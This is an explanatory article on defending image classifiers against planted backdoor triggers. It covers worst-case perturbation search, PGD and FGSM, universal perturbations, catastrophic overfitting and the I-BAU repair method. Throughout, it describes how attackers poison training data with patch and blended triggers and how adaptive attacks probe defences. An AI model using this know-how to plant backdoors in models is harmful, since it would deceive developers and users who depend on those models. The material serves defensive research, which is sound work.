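# Training defences against worst-case backdoor triggers inside an L-infinity ball

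## What is a worst-case trigger, and what does the defender train against?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. One family of defences uses a method from research on adversarial examples, which are small input changes that make a neural network err. A defender who does not know the trigger searches all changes below a fixed size for the one that most harms the model's performance, called the worst-case trigger, and then trains the model to answer correctly despite it. The defender uses this change as a substitute for the real trigger, and the two may look nothing alike.

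### A red square in the training data

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) added a small red square to a random 1% of those images and changed their labels to class 0 ("airplane"). A network trained on the altered dataset learns to tell horses from ships, but it also learns that a red square means class 0. An attacker can then paste the red square into a horse photograph that the model classifies correctly to make the model classify it as an airplane.

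The red square is the trigger. Class 0 is the target label, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered, here 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target label. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) exclude images whose true class is the target when they compute the ASR in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, because classifying those images correctly would otherwise count as a successful attack.

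The attacker wants both clean accuracy and ASR to be high. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 and a poisoning rate of 10%, Wei and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 91.32% and an ASR of 95.03%. The model still classified only 4.67% of the triggered images correctly. They call this share robust accuracy (R-ACC), but "recovered accuracy" is a plainer name, since it measures how many triggered images are correctly classified again.

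A backdoor attack can succeed while barely changing clean accuracy. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture on clean CIFAR-10 and on a copy with 10% of the images poisoned by a patch. Clean accuracy was 91.19% for the clean model and 90.46% for the poisoned one, which had an ASR of 99.93%. A developer who tests only on clean held-out images would probably accept either model. Attackers do face a trade-off when they poison more images. In another set of runs, Wei and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 10% to 50%, which increased the ASR from 93.79% to 98.39% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.82% to 83.61%.

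The patch attack goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which first used a single bright pixel in the corner of handwritten digit images as the trigger. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor. The researchers then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their backdoored detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

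Networks learn such patterns easily because the pattern is the same every time. Horses differ from one photograph to the next, so the parameter updates they produce partly cancel, while the updates from the poisoned images all point in the same direction and add up. Zhu and colleagues give this explanation and observed the effect early in training, when a shallow side branch of the network learned the backdoor faster than the deep main branch.

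Backdoor attacks often use false labels, but they don't have to. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes dirty-label attacks, like the red square, from clean-label attacks, in which the attacker changes only the image and each poisoned image keeps a plausible label. The survey also covers triggers that are much harder to notice than a patch, such as faint blended patterns and slight geometric warps.

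### The ball of allowed changes

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, every one an integer from 0 to 255. A perturbation, written δ, is a list of 3,072 amounts to add to them. Its L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single amount:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L-infinity ball of radius ε contains every perturbation that changes each colour value by at most ε.

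Most papers rescale colour values from 0–255 to 0–1 and give the radius on that scale. A radius of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 of the original steps, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A radius of 0.2 allows up to 51 steps, so the same value can end up anywhere from 69 to 171. The smaller radius is customary for changes that people are not supposed to notice. Wei and colleagues use the larger one to repair poisoned models.

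The limit applies to each value separately, and all 3,072 may move at once. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture therefore fits easily. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, work this out for blended triggers, where the attacker mixes a pattern τ into the image x at strength α:

$$\pi(x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\tau$$

Blending changes each value by α(τ − x), and since τ and x both lie between 0 and 1, no value moves by more than α. A pattern blended in at strength α = 0.2 therefore always lies inside the ball of radius 0.2. A solid red square usually lies outside it, because overwriting the few pixels it covers can change their values by more than 0.2.

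### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defender's task the form that later work on backdoors took over. They trace such formulations to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose work on minimising the maximum risk dates from the 1930s and 1940s. For an L-infinity ball the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

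Here θ denotes the model's parameters, (x, y) is an image and its label drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and 𝔼 is the average over such pairs. The perturbation δ can be anything in the ball of radius ε. The defender trains the model to lower the defence objective L, while δ is chosen to raise it. The simplest choice for L is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label y. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

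In the formula, the inner maximisation holds the model fixed and searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, as an attacker would. The outer minimisation then changes the parameters to make the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice the two steps alternate, with a new search after every update because the old perturbation may no longer be the worst. The defender therefore trains against a series of perturbations, each computed against the current model, rather than a fixed trigger.

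If the inner maximum is small for an image, no change within the ball can do much damage to the model's answer on that image. This makes the approach attractive, but it depends on finding the true maximum. Even at radius 8/255, a single CIFAR-10 image allows up to 17 to the power 3,072 combinations of whole-number pixel changes, a number with 3,780 digits. Defenders can't try them all, so they follow the gradient of the loss and accept an approximate maximum.

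A backdoor trigger such as the red square is the same on every image, whereas the formula above lets δ differ from image to image. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, therefore move the maximum outside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Now a single δ must serve for all n images. Here f_θ is the model and C is the radius, which Zeng and colleagues apply to the perturbation's Euclidean length in their algorithm. Suppose, for example, that the ball held only three perturbations, P, Q and R, and the dataset only two images. P raises the loss on the first image to 4 and leaves the second at 0, Q does the reverse, and R brings both to 3. A search per image picks P for the first and Q for the second, for an average loss of 4, while a search for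 one shared perturbation picks R, for an average of 3. The per-input worst case is always at least as bad as the universal one, so a defender who trains against it must make the model resist more, including combinations of changes that no single fixed trigger could produce.

### Why search for the worst case at all?

If the defender knew that the trigger was a red square, they could counter the backdoor by pasting red squares on correctly labelled images and training on those. In practice, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target label. In the setting Zhu and colleagues study, the defender does not even know whether the data are poisoned.

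A defender who does not know the trigger can still limit its effect by training against the worst case. If the trigger lies somewhere in the ball, the most damaging perturbation in the ball harms the model at least as much as the trigger does. In terms of error rates, Wei and colleagues prove that the share of images the trigger sends to the target label cannot exceed the share that some allowed perturbation can push into a wrong class. Reducing the second share therefore lowers the upper limit on the first. This guarantee depends on the trigger lying in the ball, which Wei and colleagues state as an explicit assumption. They consider it mild because attackers want their triggers to go unnoticed.

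The defender also has to choose an objective without knowing the target label. An attacker optimising a trigger would lower the loss on that label, pulling every image towards "airplane", for example. Zeng and colleagues instead raise the loss on the correct label, which pushes an image of a horse away from "horse" whatever the attacker's target is.

Some evidence suggests that a search of this kind tends to find the backdoor. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that adversarial perturbations computed on a backdoored model cause it to assign clean images to the backdoor's target class disproportionately often. The backdoor is apparently one of the easier ways to make the model fail.

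A defender who has recovered the original trigger still has reason to look for others. Abad and colleagues studied backdoored models in which repair had reduced the original trigger's success rate to the level of random guessing, and found other patterns that still produced the target label more than 90% of the time. They think of the backdoor as a region in the model's internal representation that many different input patterns can reach. A high success rate alone is weak evidence that a pattern uses the backdoor, because a targeted search can also exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. They therefore also compared the internal shift that these patterns cause with the shift that the original trigger causes.

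### Adversarial examples and triggers

An ordinary adversarial example needs no poisoning. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier on clean data to 99.2% accuracy, and a one-step gradient attack with radius 0.3 cut that to 6.4%. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas an attacker plants a backdoor deliberately. An adversarial perturbation is also usually computed for a single image, while the attacker with the red square can paste the same square on any image without any computation at test time.

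Using the same pattern on many inputs is only weak evidence that the pattern is a backdoor trigger. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single faint pattern, added to natural images, makes an unpoisoned classifier mislabel most of them. Some backdoor attacks also generate a different trigger for each input. A better test, used by Wang and Zhao (2025) in *BackWeak*, is to apply the trigger to a clean model, where a genuine trigger should have almost no effect. What they call a weak trigger may raise the clean model's rate of predicting the target label by at most a small margin, such as 0.1. They argue that several published backdoor attacks do badly on this test because their triggers are strong adversarial perturbations that would fool even an unpoisoned model.

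Khaddaj and colleagues point out that adding a tennis ball to a picture from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, can push an unpoisoned classifier towards the answer "tennis ball". They argue that most definitions would count this as a backdoor, and conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. Defenders who use the min-max problem make their assumption when they choose the ball.

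The inner search returns whichever perturbation hurts the model most, whether the weakness came from an attacker or from ordinary training, so the defender has to remove both kinds of weakness. In one repair run on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, Wei and colleagues found that the share of images that some allowed perturbation could flip was 96 percentage points higher than the share that the real trigger could flip, so most of what the model was learning to resist in that run was unrelated to the backdoor.

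### Where the optimisation appears

The same optimisation is useful in three settings. First, a developer whose training data may be poisoned can use adversarial training from the start. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), this kept backdoor success at 5% or below, while ordinary training let it reach 100%. However, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that the benefit depends on the type of perturbation. Second, the owner of a poisoned model can repair it by solving the min-max problem on a small clean dataset, which could be as small as 100 images in the experiments of Zeng and colleagues. Third, a researcher can test a defence by acting as an attacker who knows it. Zhu and colleagues do this by optimising triggers inside a ball of radius 8/255 on a surrogate model, which stands in for a victim's model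 that the attacker cannot access.

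## How is the most damaging perturbation in the ball computed?

The search for the worst perturbation uses the gradient of the defence objective with respect to the input. For each colour value in the image, this gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, which computes the parameter gradients in ordinary training, also yields the input gradient if it continues back to the image. The search that needs the least computation uses this gradient once, and stronger searches recompute it after every small change to the perturbation.

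### A single signed step

For small perturbations the loss is close to a straight-line function of δ:

$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y) \approx L(\theta,x,y) + g\cdot\delta, \qquad g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$$

The search then has to make g·δ, the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ, as large as possible while no δᵢ exceeds ε in size. The defender can maximise each product on its own, because no value's limit depends on the others. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, where it is negative the best choice is −ε, and either way the product contributes ε|gᵢ|. Therefore

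$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|, \qquad \text{reached at } \delta^*=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

If an input has three values, the gradient is g = (2, −1, 0.5) and the radius is 0.1, the most damaging perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the loss by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. In a Euclidean (L2) ball of the same radius, the whole perturbation can have a length of at most 0.1, so the most damaging one points along the gradient. It is roughly (0.087, −0.044, 0.022) and raises the loss by about 0.23.

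The signed step's advantage over the Euclidean step grows with the number of values. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image had gradients of equal size, the signed step would gain √3072, or about 55, times as much. Many changes that are each too faint to notice can therefore add up to a large change in the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this reasoning to build the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They suggested that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of images perturbed with a single signed step, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

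The signs of the changes matter far more than their size. In the three-value example, the gains at the ball's eight corners range from −0.35 to 0.35, and a corner chosen at random gains zero on average. Gao and colleagues compared random and searched perturbations on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with a blended trigger, where the ASR was 98.47% without a defence. Training against searched perturbations of radius 4/255, about 0.016, cut the ASR to 4.56% and left a clean accuracy of 87.17%. Training with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 left almost the same clean accuracy, 86.92%, but cut the ASR only to 56.86%.

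### Projected gradient descent

A straight line is a good approximation only near the image. If the loss curves, the gradient at the starting point may have the wrong signs for the far corner of the ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking shorter steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta_t,\,y))\big)$$

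Here α is the step size. The method has "descent" in its name because it descends on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. In full, it runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting perturbation, usually a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the input gradient at the perturbed image.
3. Add α to every value with a positive gradient and subtract α from every value with a negative one.
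4. Clip each entry of the perturbation to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Clip the perturbed image to valid colour values.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.
7. If there is compute to spare, restart from another random point and keep whichever perturbation gives the highest loss.

The clipping in step 4 is the "projection". If a perturbation has left the ball, clipping moves it to the nearest point inside by reducing any change larger than the radius to the radius. Step 5 matters for very bright and very dark pixels. With a radius of 8, a colour value of 250 could rise to 258, but the maximum is 255.

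In T steps of size α, the search can change a value by at most Tα. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 in a ball of radius 8. With this standard setting, a search that starts from the original image can reach the edge of the ball in four steps, but one that starts at −8 on some value can get no further than +6. On handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01 for a radius of 0.3. If Tα is much smaller than the radius, the search cannot reach most of the ball, however good the gradients are. The adaptive attack of Zhu and colleagues uses three steps of 0.001 in a ball of radius 0.031, which with signed steps would cover about a tenth of the radius per search.

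Against an undefended network, the first few steps cause most of the drop in accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network normally to 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A single signed step reduced that to 32.7%, seven PGD steps to 4.1% and twenty to 3.5%. When the same architecture was trained with PGD, its accuracy under these three attacks was 56.1%, 50.0% and 45.8%, so a model that already resists weak searches takes more effort to test. Restarts also make the search stronger. On their PGD-trained digit classifier, accuracy fell from 93.2% under one search of 40 steps to 89.3% under 20 searches of 100 steps, which took 50 times the compute. They saw no need for restarts during training, since each image gets a new random start every time it is used.

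PGD can still stop at a local maximum, a point where no small move raises the loss although a more damaging perturbation exists elsewhere. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 searches from random starts on each of several images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, often at nearly right angles to one another, but the final losses were almost equal. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

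Later tests showed that PGD can miss successful perturbations that stronger attacks find. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained CIFAR-10 models with more than twenty methods and attacked them all with PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of stronger attacks. A model trained with PGD and averaged weights kept 54.17% accuracy under 50 PGD steps but 50.49% under AutoAttack. For SSAT, a training method that takes less compute, the figures were 51.46% and 38.33%. Fifty steps of PGD therefore missed successful perturbations for roughly 4 in every 100 images on the first model and 13 in every 100 on the second.

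### One perturbation per image, or one for all

So far the search has treated each image separately. Suppose a second image has the gradient (−2, −1, 0.5). Its own best perturbation is (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which again gains 0.35. If both images must share one perturbation, the best choice depends on the average of their gradients, (0, −1, 0.5). The first coordinates cancel, so the best shared perturbation gains only 0.15 on average. Setting its first value to +0.1 gives a gain of 0.35 on the first image and −0.05 on the second, which still averages 0.15.

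A universal search averages the input gradients over a batch of images and takes the sign of the result. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) builds this step into training. The method keeps a single perturbation throughout. For each batch, it updates the model's weights once, moves the perturbation one signed step along the averaged gradient, and projects it back into the ball. The perturbation improves over many batches, so the method doesn't need a new multi-step search for each batch.

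Averaging the gradients before taking the sign can give a larger gain than computing the best perturbation for each image and adding the results. If the second image's gradient were changed to (−0.5, −1, 0.5), the average would be (0.75, −1, 0.5), which allows a gain of 0.225. Adding the separate perturbations would give zero in the first coordinate, because the signs cancel, and a gain of only 0.15. Zeng and colleagues point to this kind of cancellation in an existing algorithm for universal perturbations, which adds up perturbations computed for single images. When they used that algorithm to repair backdoored models, the ASR fell slowly and erratically, and varied widely across 20 runs.

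*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) found that training against per-input perturbations also protects surprisingly well against universal ones, but the models lost more clean accuracy than necessary. Training on a tighter upper bound of the universal loss achieved high robustness with a smaller drop in accuracy. A defender who expects a fixed patch or pattern therefore has reason to search for a shared perturbation, though triggers that differ from image to image are a reason to search for a separate one for each image.

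### Towards a guessed label or away from the true one

The searches described so far are untargeted: they raise the loss on the correct label and accept any wrong answer. A targeted search picks a wrong label t and lowers the loss on it instead. The single-step version, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives, has a minus sign and the chosen label in place of the true one:

$$x' = x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t)\big)$$

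Untargeted and targeted searches can push a classifier's scores in different directions. The classifier computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. If it gives a horse photograph a probability of 0.6 for "horse", 0.3 for "deer" and 0.1 for "airplane", an untargeted search with cross-entropy loss pushes the three scores with weights of −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. It pushes three times as hard towards "deer" as towards "airplane" because "deer" is the more likely mistake. A search aimed at "airplane" uses weights of −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9, so it pushes the "deer" score down.

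If the attacker's target label is "airplane", an untargeted search may therefore push images towards "deer" and miss the backdoor. It may still find the backdoor, because the input gradient also depends on how sensitive each class score is to the pixels, and a backdoor can make the target's score unusually sensitive. A targeted search avoids the problem only if the defender guesses the right label. Without a guess, the defender has to search once for every class, which means ten searches on CIFAR-10. Zeng and colleagues criticise earlier repair methods for the heavy computation needed to reconstruct a trigger for each class, and for assuming that the attacker targets only a few classes.

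### Why the model update treats the perturbation as fixed

After the search, the defender adds the perturbation to the image and updates the model as in ordinary training. This looks like a shortcut because the worst perturbation depends on the model's parameters, and the update ignores that dependence.

In the three-value example, ignoring it is harmless. If a small parameter update moves the gradient from (2, −1, 0.5) to (2.1, −1.1, 0.4), its signs stay the same, and so does the best perturbation. When the maximum lies inside the ball instead of at a corner, the loss is flat there, and a slight shift of the perturbation has no first-order effect. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, makes this general. If δ* is the only maximiser, then

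$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y) \;=\; \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

The version that Mądry and colleagues use has three requirements. The set of allowed perturbations must be compact, which for a ball means it is bounded and includes its edge. The loss must be differentiable in the parameters, with a gradient that varies continuously with both the parameters and the perturbation. And δ* must maximise the loss over the whole ball.

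Mądry and colleagues' version of the theorem requires the loss to be differentiable, not convex, so non-convexity alone does not rule out neural networks. Zeng and colleagues object that the theorem holds only for convex loss functions, but that is true only of some versions, such as the one in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which assumes a function that is convex in the parameters. Common network components such as ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, create kinks where the loss has no gradient, but Mądry and colleagues expect training almost never to land exactly on one.

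Zeng and colleagues' other objection, that the search does not find the true maximum, applies to both versions. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" for this reason, and relies on the good results of adversarial training in practice. A poor search can even stop training. In a toy problem from *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the search has to maximise max(x′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1. The maximum is at x′ = 1, but the function is flat below zero, so a search that starts there never moves, and the model update computed from that point is also zero.

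More often, stopping the search early yields a perturbation that is not the worst in the ball but is still useful for training. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is at least the worst case in a smaller region around it, so the update still makes progress against that region. This does not guarantee progress against the rest of the ball. Zeng and colleagues' repair method adds a correction for how an imperfect perturbation would change if the parameters changed.

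Even a perfect search leaves a difficulty when several perturbations tie for the worst. Mądry and colleagues inferred from Danskin's theorem that a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) refuted this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Suppose, for example, that a model has two parameters and that perturbations P and Q tie. The parameter gradient of the loss is (2, 1) under P and (−1, 1) under Q. A defender who finds P and steps by −0.1 times its gradient changes the parameters by (−0.2, −0.1). To first order, the loss falls by 0.5 under P but rises by 0.1 under Q, so the worst-case loss rises by 0.1. Lowering only the second parameter by 0.1 would have reduced both losses by 0.1.

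The flaw can be fixed by taking all the tied perturbations into account when choosing the update. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which applies the argument to language models, also attributes the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example. It is unclear how much the flaw harms training in practice. Latorre and colleagues report that standard PGD training still performs better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, and that current theory cannot explain why.

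### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on single-step perturbations can fail more seriously. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on FGSM perturbations of radius 8. It correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed test images, compared with 90.3% of clean ones, but seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. The network had learned to handle only the narrow set of perturbations in the ball that a single step produces.

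Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020 that this failure can begin abruptly in a training run that had been going well, and researchers now call it catastrophic overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes it from robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines gradually.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) measured the collapse in FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. Validation accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and a rerun with more frequent checkpoints showed that the drop took about 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse, and the training loss barely changed. Pan also evaluated weights along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights.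 The loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. The loss therefore gave gradient descent almost no signal to move the weights back.

A defender who checks a repaired model with only a few PGD steps could mistake it for an unusually robust one. After the collapse, accuracy under three steps of 2/255 each rose to 86%, but ten steps broke the model.

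Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace the collapse to the fixed step size. When they tested a collapsed model with single steps of different lengths, accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The model had learned to answer correctly near the points that training perturbations reached, and the loss had become strongly curved in between. Their method, SORA, adjusts the step to this curvature. In the three-value example, the loss initially climbs at a rate of 3.5 along the signed direction. If the rate has halved to 1.75 after a step of 0.1, a quadratic curve peaks at 0.2, so a longer step would do more damage. If the rate has reversed to −3.5, the peak was at 0.05 and the step overshot it.

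SORA estimates this change from gradients that training has already computed on earlier batches, so the adjustment adds almost no computation. It also draws each value's step at random between zero and the estimated optimum. On CIFAR-10, SORA nearly always used the largest step it allows. The method made a large difference on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, where it ended with 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with about 1.9% for two established single-step remedies.

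In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapsed network to a backdoored one. With a radius of 16/255, their final CIFAR-10 model reached 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under ten PGD steps. They argue that the FGSM perturbations contain a pattern typical of each class, and that the network learns to predict the class from this pattern, much as it would learn a trigger. To test this, they added a training term that pushes each perturbation away from the running average for its class. The network did not collapse, and its accuracy under ten PGD steps ended at 33.99%. This result fits their explanation, but it also fits that of Teymourian and colleagues, because the added term makes the perturbations more varied. Under either explanation, a defender who uses less computation for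 the search risks training a new shortcut into the model while trying to remove an old one.

Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best value. Pan tested the reset with a single-step method that, when used alone, collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, but Pan calculates that this result is still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights also lose their robustness.

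### What each extra step costs

Each step of the search needs one forward and one backward pass, about as much work as an ordinary training update. Training therefore takes eight forward-backward passes per image with a seven-step search and two with a single-step search, compared with one for ordinary training. Over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, that comes to 40 million passes for seven steps, 10 million for one step and 5 million for ordinary training.

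Well-designed single-step methods now come close to multi-step training in accuracy under attack and take much less time. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training with averaged weights took 7,027 seconds on CIFAR-10 and reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. LIET, the strongest published single-step method on two of the three datasets, reached 49.99% in 2,605 seconds. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET was slightly more accurate than PGD training, at 19.88% against 19.77%, and took well under half the time. Pan's guarded method later reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 in 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

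The single-step methods in the benchmark use a search that takes less compute, but this only partly explains their results, because they also average their weights. Averaging the weights raised the accuracy of PGD training from 44.33% to 50.49% and added about a minute, so comparing these methods with plain PGD training would make the single step look better than it is. Some single-step methods are also unreliable. NuAT came within 0.4 points of averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 but reached only 10.20% on Tiny ImageNet, about half of what PGD training achieved.

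Extra steps add little computation when a defender repairs a finished model on a small clean dataset. A search of 100 steps on 100 clean images takes 10,000 passes, a fifth of what one ordinary epoch on CIFAR-10 needs. Such a defender also has more reason to use many steps, because Mądry and colleagues found that a single step comes close to PGD only when the radius is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear across the ball. Wei and colleagues repair models with a radius of 0.2, more than six times the radius of 8/255 in the benchmark results.

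## Can one shared perturbation reveal and remove an unknown trigger?

A company that downloads a trained classifier usually gets the weights without the training data. If the model contains a backdoor, the company has no poisoned images to examine and too few images of its own to train a replacement. Zeng and colleagues designed Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), published in October 2021, for this situation. The method needs only the poisoned model and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. It searches for one perturbation that raises the average loss across these images, updates the model to lower that loss, and repeats.

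### Searching without a target label

Earlier defences also searched for the trigger, but one label at a time. Neural Cleanse, a widely used defence from 2019, computes for each label the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that label. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to its target label, so the patch for that label should be unusually small. The defence flags labels whose patch size is an outlier, pastes their patches on clean images, and fine-tunes the model to label those images correctly. Zeng and colleagues treat this as a special case of their min-max problem, in which the defender solves the inner and outer problems separately and ignores that the most damaging patch changes with the model.

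The outlier test works only if the attacker has left most labels untargeted. If nine labels need patches of about 80 pixels and the tenth needs 10, the tenth stands out. But if the attacker has targeted seven of the ten labels, the median patch is also small, so no small patch looks unusual. When Zeng and colleagues planted seven triggers with seven different targets in a CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse flagged nothing.

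I-BAU searches for a shared perturbation that raises the loss on the correct label, so the defender doesn't have to guess a target or assume that targets are rare. A trigger for "airplane" still produces a high loss. On a balanced CIFAR-10 set, it misleads the model on nine images in ten, since the rest are already airplanes. If it lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.01 on those nine, the average loss is about 4.1. An all-to-all attack, in which one trigger moves every image to the next class in the list, also raises the loss on every correct label, even though it has no single target for a targeted search to find.

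The search can still miss the trigger if another shared perturbation raises the average loss above 4.1. I-BAU removes a backdoor more directly than it reveals one, because it doesn't identify a target label or determine whether the model had a backdoor at all. Neural Cleanse attempts both.

### Why plain alternation was erratic

The obvious algorithm computes a universal perturbation with an existing method, updates the model on the perturbed images, and repeats. Zeng and colleagues found this procedure erratic across 20 runs on a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor.

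They blame both the cancellation between perturbations computed for single images and the model update, which treats the resulting perturbation as if it were the worst possible one. A model trained against a moderately effective perturbation may remain vulnerable to a much more effective one, and how effective each perturbation is depends partly on luck.

On the same task, a single I-BAU update disabled the backdoor. The ASR also fell more smoothly within each run, and clean accuracy ended slightly higher. However, I-BAU differs from the plain algorithm in two ways: it searches by gradient ascent on the average loss instead of adding up separate perturbations, and it corrects the model update for the imperfect search. The 20 runs cannot separate the two effects, so the correction may account for only part of the improvement.

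### Deriving the correction

Let H(δ, θ) be the average loss on the clean images when the defender adds δ to all of them, and let δ(θ) be the perturbation that the search returns for a model with parameters θ. The defender wants to lower H(δ(θ), θ). The parameters affect this quantity directly, and they also affect it by changing which perturbation the search returns. The chain rule gives a term for each:

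$$\frac{d}{d\theta}H(\delta(\theta),\theta)=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta H}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\Big)^{\top}\nabla_\delta H}_{\text{through the perturbation}}$$

Ordinary adversarial training keeps only the direct term of the gradient, which treats the perturbation δ as fixed. This is enough at a maximum inside the ball where ∇_δH is zero. If the search for δ stopped early, the defender also needs dδ/dθ, which measures how δ changes with the parameters.

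One way to get it is to differentiate through every step of the search, but this requires keeping all the steps in memory. The implicit function theorem offers a shortcut. If δ(θ) is a flat maximum for every θ near the current one, then ∇_δH(δ(θ), θ) stays at zero as θ changes, so its derivative with respect to θ is also zero:

$$\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\,\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}+\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\delta}{d\theta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H$$

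The Hessian ∇²_δδH describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the perturbation. The other matrix describes how ∇_δH changes with the parameters. The second equation requires the Hessian to be invertible.

Oddly, the formula is exact at a flat maximum, where the term it belongs to is zero anyway. Zeng and colleagues apply it where the search has stopped early and the formula is only approximate. They justify this by analogy with second-order optimisation methods, which tolerate inaccurate second derivatives.

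A one-dimensional example shows that the approximation can work well. Let H = θδ − δ²/2, with θ = 2. The maximum is at δ = 2, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2. If the search stops at δ = 1.5, the direct term is only 1.5. The loss is still rising with δ at a rate of 0.5, and the formula gives dδ/dθ = 1, so the correction adds 0.5. The total is 2, which matches the true gradient exactly only because this loss is quadratic.

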